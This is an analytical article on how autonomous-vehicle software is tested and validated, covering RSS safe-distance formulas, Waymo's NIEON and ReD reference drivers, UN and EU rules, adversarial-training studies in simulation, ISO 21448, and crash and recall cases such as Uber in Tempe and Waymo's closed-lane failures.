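v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

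Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst: the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the car behind accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes only gently, at b. With ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 7 m/s², the cut-in needs

15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 34.6 ≈ 77 metres

The other car moved into a space far smaller than that, so under RSS it created the danger. The vehicle under test escapes blame if it responds properly, which means braking at 5 m/s² or more after half a second. That takes 10.4 metres if the other car holds its speed. From 10 metres, then, the vehicle can do exactly what the braking rule demands and still crash, although braking at 7 m/s² would have saved it. (A more general RSS principle is that a driver must avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another. It would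 ask for the harder braking, but the distance formula doesn't include it.)

RSS is attractive because anyone who has the positions and speeds can check the verdict, but the verdict depends on parameters that somebody has to choose. For example, assuming that the car in front can brake at no more than 5 m/s² reduces the safe distance from 77 metres to 63.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its software with a driver model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. No real driver matches the model, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used the model before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

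NIEON has no fixed reaction time. Its response time depends on how quickly the surprise unfolds:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event until the danger is clear. It is short when a pedestrian darts out and longer when a car drifts slowly across a lane marking. Waymo fitted the line to recordings of human drivers who were watching the road. It can make the standard stricter by lowering the intercept, which is roughly like choosing a driver who reacts faster. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

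NIEON has one advantage over any human driver, because it tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. Partly for this reason, Waymo doesn't require its software to beat NIEON in every scenario. It sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and in each group the software must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. The same limits apply to all vehicle conflicts combined, and to all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The software can therefore hit someone whom NIEON would have missed and still pass, as long as it does better elsewhere in the group.

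The test for the two cities had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the software passed. Kusano and colleagues don't give the number of collisions for the software or NIEON, so an outsider can't tell whether it passed narrowly. The result also isn't a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they happen. Waymo avoids filling the library with scenarios in which NIEON always or never avoids a crash, since these wouldn't separate good software from bad.

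One release showed that a change to the software can also change the standard it is tested against. The new version braked early and hard for crossing pedestrians, where the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. Simulated collisions rose, but the change also affected when NIEON began its own manoeuvre, and the software still passed. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and left the testing programme unchanged.

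Scanlon and colleagues report results from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler. In 16 conflicts that another road user started, Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. The difference of two crashes is small, but the difference in remaining injury risk, 7% against 16%, is larger. The paper came out in April 2026, but Kusano and colleagues had already cited the 84% in 2022. The 16 cases also match the 2021 study's 39 responder cases, minus the 20 that needed no hard manoeuvre and the three rear-end crashes, so the software probably dates from about the time of that study.

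### ReD

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a more elaborate model called ReD, for Reference Driver. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. ReD also chooses what to do and can change its mind as the event unfolds. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain the mechanism, which repeats many times a second:

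1. The simulated driver estimates where the other vehicle is from how large it looks and how fast it is growing. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed.
2. It imagines many possible futures for the other vehicle, favouring those in which that vehicle obeys the rules.
3. If its current plan leads somewhere bad, such as a crash, surprise builds up.
4. When the surprise reaches a threshold, the driver drops the plan and looks for a better one, weighing the risk of a crash against harsh braking, lost speed and leaving the lane.

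In one run, a car ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake. This 1.4-second total depended on the situation, whereas the timetable in Regulation 157 would give the same delay every time.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that strays across the road. They then tested it without changes on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a Canadian driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about drivers, although there were only 26 human responses for each version of the turn.

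It is less clear that a faithful copy of human drivers is a good standard. When the oncoming car strayed at a medium angle, most people in the driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans cut that to 51.6%. In one version of the right turn, removing the build-up of surprise prevented every crash. Better responses were therefore possible, but the full model missed them because it copies people, who miss them too. If ReD is the standard, a machine that crashes in these situations has done nothing wrong. That seems fair as a minimum requirement for letting a car on the road, but it doesn't seem a good reason to stop looking for ways to prevent these crashes.

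The published tests also don't cover the pedestrian behind the van. They involve one other vehicle, which doesn't react to the driver, and Schumann and colleagues note that the model needs further work to represent how people notice someone stepping into the road from the side. Waymo says it uses ReD to assess its software and could run it automatically on thousands of scenarios, but the announcement gives no results for the software.

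### Marking your own exam

Waymo wrote the driving software, the human model, the simulator and most of the scenario library, and it sets the pass mark. It has reasons for building its own standard, since police records contain little about how people moved before a crash, and an average over all drivers would include drunk and distracted ones. Kusano and colleagues argue that people reasonably expect a driver to be sober and attentive.

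There are some outside checks. Three of the seven people who wrote the ReD paper work at Delft University of Technology, a scientific journal reviewed it, and the human data for the right turn came from a separate study. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can look for cases where the model is too lenient. No outsider, however, picks the scenarios, sets the intercept and runs a current release of the software. Waymo has built an AI critic to find bad driving so that the software is not, in its words, "grading its own homework", but because the critic is Waymo's own, it is not an outside check.

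### What authorities accept

The European Union has approved driverless systems under its own rules since 2022. Manufacturers must show how the system handles a set of traffic scenarios, and may use simulation if they show that it is credible. The rules limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit in March, but only for cars that park themselves.

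While parking, at no more than 30 km/h, these cars must avoid every collision with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path in the direction of travel, whether or not a careful human could have avoided it. A car with a half-second reaction needs about 9 metres to stop at 30 km/h, but only about 2 at 10 km/h, so the rule mostly requires driving slowly wherever someone might step out. The tests include objects just behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp, and moving objects that are hidden from the car at first. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

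On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One of the two texts, a UN Regulation numbered 185 in the drafts that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and each country decides whether to write it into its law.

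GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the technical regulation requires: a system for managing safety inside the company, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft relied on this argument instead of a single performance threshold. A simulated crash therefore doesn't automatically fail the vehicle, but the manufacturer must be able to explain it.

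An amendment listed on GlobalAutoRegs from two weeks before the vote would require manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and its limits. According to Connected Automated Driving, the January draft required driving at least as safe as a competent and careful human's. How to assess that is apparently still undecided, because a later working-group agenda on GlobalAutoRegs lists it for discussion.

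The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and crash protection but not how driving software should handle a cut-in. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls, as it did over the school buses. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and some, such as California, require permits. So the company largely decides for itself whether a simulated result is good enough for launch. In January the American delegate said the government intended to publish the draft UN regulation for public comment.

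### Can anyone trust the simulator?

All these verdicts depend on the simulator. If it lets the vehicle under test brake at 8 m/s² when the real car manages 7, software with a half-second reaction time needs 8 metres in the cut-in instead of 8.6. With a gap of 8.3 metres, the software would then pass in simulation but crash on the road. Running the reference driver in the same simulator cancels part of this kind of error, since both brake better than they would on the road. It does not correct errors in the simulated sensors, because those affect only the software.

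UN guidelines on validating automated driving call for evidence on five points about a simulator: what it can represent, how closely its results match measurements, whether its code and data are sound, whether the people running it are competent, and whether it suits the particular test. The last point matters because a simulator that is good enough for testing a motorway cut-in may be useless for testing how a vehicle responds to a child behind a van.

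Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists and a person behind the wheel. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. These criteria are meant to ensure that any simulator error makes the software look worse. The check is sensible but limited, because the totals could agree even if different scenarios ended in a crash, and soft dummies of people can't confirm the half of the library that involves vehicles. Waymo also ran the whole test about ten times with the same software, and the collision score for a group of scenarios rarely changed by more than 1.5% of the scenarios in that group.

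Road tests reveal scenarios missing from the library. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over. Of these, 106 were of a kind the library didn't cover, and many of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

Monitoring in service also covers crashes that the simulated test leaves out by design. In the test, Waymo's collision count excludes impacts to the rear of its car and any that happen while the car is stationary, and the test doesn't estimate whether an emergency stop would make somebody else crash. Waymo's road record counts crashes regardless of fault, and through March 2026 it showed 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Software that responded to every cut-in by stopping abruptly in its lane could do well in the simulated test,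 but any resulting rear-end crashes would appear in the road record.

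## Does training on generated danger make machines safer?

When a simulated crash exposes a real fault, engineers can fix the software by hand or train it on that and similar scenarios. In simulation, training on generated attacks usually makes driving programs crash less. The gains tend to be modest, and some programs become slower or leave the road more often.

### The training loop

A fixed set of attacks teaches less and less as a driving program learns to handle them. Closed-loop adversarial training therefore keeps generating new attacks against the program as it currently drives. The best-known version, a 2023 method called CAT, is now the baseline that newer methods try to beat. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, build on its way of choosing attacks. The loop runs like this:

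1. The program drives through a recorded scene in a simulator, which stores the path it took.
2. A traffic model proposes a number of paths, typically 32, for one nearby car.
3. The attack generator picks the path with the highest value of P(attacker takes this path) × P(program's path, given the attack) × P(the two collide).
4. The program drives the altered scene. It earns a reward for progress and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road.
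5. Training adjusts the program, and the loop starts again with its new behaviour.

Suppose the generator uses the program's last five drives to predict what the program will do next. A cut-in that has a probability of 0.1 and would have hit the car in three of those drives scores 0.1 × 3/5 = 0.06. A wild swerve that has a probability of 0.01 and would have hit the car in all five scores 0.01 × 5/5 = 0.01, so the generator chooses the cut-in.

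If J is the total reward, the program tries to raise it and the attacker tries to lower it:

max (over driving programs) min (over attackers) average J

This formula does not guarantee that the worst attack is useful for training. If braking, swerving and carrying on all end in the same crash and the same penalty, the program gets no information about which to choose. It can only learn that such situations are bad, and it may respond by driving slowly everywhere.

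### Attackers modelled on real crashes

Stoler and colleagues wanted attackers that behave like people in real accidents. They started with about 1,000 surveillance videos and discarded those with poor tracking, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the crash, which left about 144 crashes. Ready-made image software tracked everyone involved and estimated their approximate paths. The researchers then labelled what each person did as safe, neutral or unsafe, depending on whether it had made the situation better or worse.

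That is too little data to train a large network, so they first trained one on Waymo's public recordings of everyday driving. A program labelled these paths automatically, using

d = danger of the real path − danger if the driver had just kept lane and speed

A path with a clearly positive d is labelled unsafe, and one with a clearly negative d is labelled safe. The network turns each path, together with the surrounding traffic, into 16 numbers, and training brings the numbers for paths with the same label closer together. Training on the crash videos then refined this arrangement.

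To choose an attacker, the system takes 32 proposed paths and keeps the six closest to the program's recent drives. It then picks the one whose 16 numbers are nearest to those of known unsafe examples. However, the network is fairly weak at recognizing danger. A simple classifier using the 16 numbers gave the right label 46.8% of the time, while guessing would be right about a third of the time.

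They added this selection step to CAT and to SEAL, an earlier system of theirs whose attackers can react during a run. They trained driving programs by trial and error on 400 scenes in the MetaDrive simulator, repeating each training run four times. The tests used 100 ordinary recordings, 100 riskier ones, and the ordinary ones altered by five attackers. One of these attackers, GOOSE, learns its attacks by trial and error. The table gives the percentage of scenes completed successfully.

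| Trained against | Ordinary | Riskier | GOOSE | CAT | SEAL | Crash-based CAT | Crash-based SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 49.8 | 29.0 | 41.0 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 35.8 | 34.8 |
| GOOSE | 43.5 | 23.0 | 36.3 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| CAT | 50.5 | 29.5 | 36.8 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Crash-based CAT | 52.2 | 33.2 | 41.2 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| SEAL | 54.5 | 36.5 | 39.2 | 34.0 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 41.0 |
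| Crash-based SEAL | 55.5 | 36.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 41.8 |

The paper's main reported gain of 9.2% is relative. In percentage points, the crash-based selection raised average success by 3.6 for CAT and 3.0 for SEAL. Standard deviations between training runs were about 2 to 11 points, so any single comparison is weak evidence. But the crash-based version did at least as well as the original in all 14 comparisons.

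The original CAT and SEAL attacks were more extreme and caused more failures than the crash-based ones, but programs trained on the crash-based attacks performed better, even against the originals. Against CAT's original attacks, for instance, the program trained on them succeeded 33.0% of the time, while the one trained on the crash-based version succeeded 38.2% of the time.

A program that had only learned to handle the attacker it trained against should do best against that attacker. This happened in only one of the five attack columns, so the table shows little sign of overfitting. This check is fairly narrow, though, because every attacker except GOOSE picks from paths proposed by the same kind of traffic model.

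The averages over all seven tests also show how the programs failed.

| Trained against | Crash | Leaves the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 39.0% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| GOOSE | 37.9% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| CAT | 28.5% | 34.7% | 36.8% |
| Crash-based CAT | 28.6% | 31.0% | 40.4% |
| SEAL | 31.3% | 28.9% | 39.8% |
| Crash-based SEAL | 30.7% | 26.5% | 42.8% |

Training with CAT lowered the crash rate by 10.5 points but raised the rate of leaving the road by 9.8 points, so overall success barely changed. Crash-based selection left the crash rate about the same, and nearly all of its gain came from keeping the car on the road. The videos do seem to matter, because without them the selection step averaged a 38.4% success rate with SEAL's attackers, slightly worse than SEAL's own selection method.

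My main doubt would be about the drivers, not the attackers: even the best program completed only 55.5% of ordinary scenes.

 Lessons that help such a weak driver may do much less for commercial software that already handles nearly all ordinary traffic.

### Choosing what to practise on

Mei and colleagues changed both the attacks and the order in which the program is exposed to them. Their system, AlignADV, tests each proposed attack by having a rule-based expert drive through it with access to everyone's future movements. The attack counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The expert keeps to its route and mostly brakes or accelerates, so the test may reject some attacks that a car could escape by swerving.

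They then fine-tuned the traffic model on pairs of paths, making the solvable path in each pair more likely and the unsolvable one less likely. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. Although only 4% were unsolvable before fine-tuning, a generator searching for the most likely crash would tend to choose those.

The second change is a curriculum, meaning a planned order of practice. A network predicts the chance p that the current program will get through a scene, without running the scene. One of its inputs is what the program does in 149 standard situations, which Mei and colleagues call its behavioural fingerprint. The chance of practising on a scene is proportional to

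1 − p

If three scenes have predicted success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the program practises on them about 7%, 36% and 57% of the time. Under this rule, any impossible scenes would get the most practice, which is a good reason to remove them first. The predictor is correct about 73% of the time. New attacks are absent at the start of training and rise to 90% of runs by the halfway point.

The experiments used MetaDrive again, with 382 of Waymo's recorded scenes for training and 98 for testing.

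| Training | Crashes, normal tests | Crashes, adversarial tests | Route completed, normal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay only | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% |
| Solvable attacks, random order | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by past results | 14.85% | 34.97% | 77.13% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted success | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% |

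The crash rates in normal traffic amount to about 18 crashes in 98 scenes for replay, 16 for CAT and 12 for the full system. Removing unsolvable attacks lowered CAT's rate by only 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. Choosing scenes by predicted success lowered the rate more, at least in normal traffic.

The full system also got its crash rate below 16% in about 564,000 simulation steps, 40.6% fewer than CAT needed. That count appears to leave out the preparation, in which the predictor learned from driving programs saved at different stages of earlier training and the expert drove through the proposed attacks.

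### Caution and forgetting

A program can avoid many crashes by hardly driving. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, measured speed and progress as well as collisions. Their generator, SAGE, combines two versions of a traffic model, one tuned mainly for aggression and the other mainly for realism. It blends the networks' parameters:

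θ = (1 − λ) × θ(realistic) + λ × θ(aggressive)

Raising λ makes the attacks harsher without retraining. While training a driving program, the researchers gradually made the attacks more aggressive and raised their frequency from 10% to 90% of runs. They then tested the program on ordinary recorded traffic, alongside programs trained in other ways.

| Trained with | Crashes | Route completed | Average speed (simulator's units) |
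|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 16% | 77% | 9.27 |
| CAT | 18% | 67% | 7.21 |
| Log replay only | 23% | 72% | 9.03 |
| Rule-based attacks | 13% | 63% | 6.00 |

The program trained on rule-based attacks crashed least, but it drove a third more slowly than the one trained on replay alone and completed less of its route. Of the three programs trained on attacks, only SAGE's kept up its speed and progress. With 70 test scenes, though, the gap between crash rates of 16% and 13% is about two crashes.

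CAT's lower route completion could also be due to forgetting, in which a network loses ordinary skills because its training concentrates on emergencies. The evidence is inconsistent, since CAT raised route completion slightly above replay alone in the 2026 experiments, which an overlapping team ran in the same simulator. How much a network forgets probably depends on details such as how often its training still includes normal traffic.

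Nie and colleagues found clearer signs of overfitting than Stoler and colleagues did. The program trained on rule-based attacks crashed in 29.3% of scenes against those attacks and 34.8% against CAT's. The program trained with CAT crashed in 29.8% of scenes against CAT's attacks and 38.9% against rule-based ones. Both still did better against the unfamiliar attacker than a program trained on replay, which crashed in about 46% of scenes in each test, so some of what they learned carried over.

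### How much danger to mix in

Unlike these programs, end-to-end models work from camera images. Researchers usually train them by imitation, so each generated scene needs a safe path for the model to copy. Xie and colleagues built such paths for scenes from RiskStage, their system for inserting attacking cars into reconstructed streets. They fine-tuned three published models, UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive, on five mixtures of ordinary and adversarial data. Even the mixture with 0% adversarial data used reconstructed images, so the comparison separates the effect of the attacks from that of the new images.

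Training with a larger share of adversarial data generally helped in open-loop tests on generated attacks. Raising that share from 0% to 100% lowered the collision rate of the models' three-second plans from 19.3% to 16.9% for UniAD, from 21.4% to 19.5% for VAD and from 19.1% to 16.7% for DiffusionDrive. The models also did slightly better on attacks from two other generators.

The closed-loop test results were different. The score below combines how well the vehicle progresses along its route, avoids collisions, stays on the road, keeps a safe time-to-collision and drives smoothly. Higher scores are better.

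| Model | Before fine-tuning | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.288 | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD | 0.214 | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.278 | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

All three models performed best with 25% or 50% adversarial data. With 100%, VAD only matched its performance before fine-tuning, and UniAD did worse than with 0%. UniAD's scores for avoiding collisions and for smooth driving both dropped, but its open-loop collision rate on ordinary recordings had improved slightly, so an engineer relying on the open-loop results would have chosen the wrong mixture.

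The percentages overstate the share of scenes with an attack, because only 549 of the 700 scenes in the adversarial set contain one. The best mixtures had attacks in roughly 20% to 40% of their scenes. The exact best mixture is also uncertain, because the closed-loop test had only ten scenarios and Xie and colleagues trained each mixture once.

Theocharous and colleagues used a similar balance for CriticalScenes, 3,789 generated frames to 4,031 real ones. They updated only the motion and planning parts of UniAD and SparseDrive, then tested both in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark that puts a car on a collision course. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved only modestly in NeuroNCAP, despite large gains in open-loop tests.

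The difference may lie in how the models plan. SparseDrive chooses from a set of typical paths, and the team added nine evasive ones to the original 18, so the model gained new manoeuvres as well as new training. SparseDrive also did best after two passes through the data and got worse over the next three, and the team reported the version from the second pass. If they chose it by its score on the same benchmark, the result is somewhat inflated.

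### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Training by trial and error rewards anything that works in the simulator, including tricks that work only there. If the simulated brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² and the real ones at 7, as in the earlier cut-in example, a program driving at 10 m/s could learn to start braking 6.5 metres from a pedestrian, and the real car would hit that person at 3 m/s.

The behaviour of other drivers can mislead a program in the same way. CAT's attackers follow a fixed path during each run, so a program may learn that a car cutting in never brakes or abandons the manoeuvre. Attack generators also exploit loopholes. When Nie and colleagues removed the requirement that attackers stay on the road, their generator learned to take shortcuts across the verge.

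The three MetaDrive studies trained and tested their programs in the same simulator, so their results cannot show whether the programs learned to drive better or to exploit the simulator's flaws. The NeuroNCAP result is stronger evidence of better driving because the test scenes came from a different system than the training scenes. But both systems reconstructed streets from nuScenes and may share some errors.

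### Evidence from real roads

These experiments all measured safety in simulation, so none shows fewer crashes on real roads. For robots, the closest evidence is Pohland and colleagues' small trial, in which a robot trained among erratic simulated pedestrians kept further away from real people. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the robot would injure fewer people.

Waymo's road record cannot show whether training on generated danger makes cars safer either, because it also reflects the company's sensors, maps, road testing and operating rules. A direct test would need two fleets whose software differed only in whether it had trained on generated danger. Detecting a 20% difference in reported crashes between them would take more than the 65 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a comparison with human drivers. A track test would be far cheaper. Engineers could stage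 the same cut-ins and pedestrian crossings with soft dummies before and after the training, and compare how close the car came to a collision each time.

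## What happens in situations the designers did not imagine?

Training on generated dangerous scenarios can only cover what the generator can produce, and real streets contain much more. A car may encounter a fallen power line, or a police officer waving it through a red light, even if nobody thought to include either in the simulator. The car industry's standard for this problem, ISO 21448, sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car would do harm in them.

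### Four areas

ISO 26262, the standard that requires a hazard analysis, deals with faults such as a dead sensor. ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) issued as a companion to it, covers cars that have no fault but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. Its goal is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, meaning that such shortcomings create no unreasonable risk. A shortcoming does harm only when a triggering condition occurs. For example, if software can't recognise a person carrying a large box, the triggering condition is someone carrying one across the road.

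The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: developers have identified the scenario, and the car copes | Area 2: developers have identified the scenario, and the car may do harm |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has identified the scenario, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody has identified the scenario, and the car would do harm |

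Developers try to find unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), which makes them known (area 2), and then improve the car until they are no longer hazardous (area 1). Nobody can prove that every hazardous scenario has been found. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard therefore requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a criterion set by the developers, as well as monitoring once the cars are in use. ISO's example of such a criterion is one accident per a set number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics.

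Which area a scenario falls in depends as much on the developers' knowledge and the current software as on the road, so a new release can move a scenario from area 1 to area 3 without anyone noticing. "Known" is also ambiguous, because developers may know that roads flood without knowing that their car would drive into the water.

### Three gaps

A test programme can miss a hazardous scenario because nobody listed that kind of event. Engineers may also have listed the event but never tested it in the combination that causes harm. For example, they may have tested pedestrians behind vans and tested low sun, but never a pedestrian behind a van with the sun in the cameras. The simulator may also be unable to represent the danger. If simulated water is only a shiny surface that doesn't affect the tyres, a car that drives through a flood will pass the test.

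More computing helps only with untested combinations, and only if the search controls every variable involved. Let x be everything an adversarial search may change, and z everything else, which stays at a default value z₀. The search looks for the x that minimises

safety margin (x, z₀)

In the cut-in at 30 and 22 m/s, x might include both speeds and the gap, while z is the grip of the road. On dry asphalt, a gap of 15 metres was enough for software that reacts in half a second. If a lorry has spilled diesel and the car can slow by only 2.5 m/s², it needs

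8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 2.5) = 16.8 metres

and crashes. A search with the grip fixed at its dry value could run for a year without finding this crash. (An action with zero probability in a traffic model is missing from a crash-rate estimate for the same reason.)

### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 43 mph. With hard braking, it could have stopped in less than 40 metres, even allowing half a second to react.

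The software kept switching between labelling her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The investigators found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the human safety operator, who had been looking at a phone, and that Uber's weak safety management contributed.

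Uber's design left out pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, although they appear in police records everywhere. A scenario generator that followed Hao and colleagues' crosswalk rule would have left them out too. The crash also combined this kind of crossing with the changing labels and the braking delay. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations.

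### After the impact

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to many side collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

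Each element of the crash was familiar, including a pedestrian knocked down by someone else and a taxi pulling over after a bump, so the combination was either untested or poorly tested. The crash would also have been hard to find in many simulators. Adaptive stress testing ends a run at the first collision, so it can't show what a car does afterwards. Even if the run continued, many simulators represent pedestrians as discs or boxes, which can't model a person lying under a car.

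### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo published its simulated video of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty taxis reached a flooded stretch of a real road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

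Somebody at Waymo had clearly imagined a flooded street, so this was not an unlisted event. But the video shows only that the simulator could draw the water, not whether the simulated water could make a car lose control, how the driving software behaved in it, or what that software had trained on. The defect also concerned higher-speed roads rather than cul-de-sacs. In April, the car detected the water but responded wrongly.

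Closed construction zones caused a longer series of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the earlier events, and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describe the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
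| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, passing between cones |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo changes the software again to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
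| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events, but it still had no final remedy at the end of November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The June repair addressed two causes. Some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, and some had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. An odd arrangement of cones can expose the recognition problem, but the priority problem appears only when a second hazard is present, so the two need different tests. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the recall, argues that familiar scenes can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs to produce new failures, and the priority problem fits this description well.

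Closed lanes belonged in area 2 by June at the latest, and the repair did not move all of them to area 1. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the autumn failures had the same two causes. The failures were rare. If the fleet kept up its spring pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it drove some 20 million miles between 1 October and 6 November, or about 2.5 million for each of the eight entries. At that rate, a short road test of the June software could easily have produced no failures.

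Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Hand signals and blocked views are both standard in tests, so this seems to be another failure to handle a combination of familiar conditions.

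### Estimating what nobody has seen

Nobody can list the hazards that nobody has identified, but it is possible to estimate how often a new kind will turn up. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a company has N incident reports sorted into types, and N₁ of the types have appeared exactly once. Then

chance that the next report is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

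If 12 types have each appeared exactly once in 3,000 reports, the chance that the next report describes a new type is 12 / 3,000, or 0.4%. The company should expect a new type about once in every 250 reports.

To see why this works, take one report out of the pile and check whether the other 2,999 include its type. For exactly 12 of the 3,000 reports, they don't. In symbols, let pᵢ be the chance that a report is of type i. The average chance that report N + 1 is of a new type is

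Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^N

and the expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by N, is

Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

The two sums differ only by one report in the exponent, which hardly matters when N is 3,000.

The estimate is fairly rough. Its standard error is about √(N₁ + 2N₂) / N, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 8, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.75%. The formula also doesn't give the number of unseen types. If each had a chance of one in 100,000 per report, it would take 400 to make up the 0.4%.

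The formula assumes that reports are independent and that the mix of incidents stays the same, but neither is quite true for a fleet. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes in one area. If those had been the only such events on record, the formula would have counted one occurrence of this type as seven, and the estimate would have been too low. Counting days instead of cars would help. A move to a new city, a first winter or a new software release changes the mix, which makes old reports less useful for predicting the next one.

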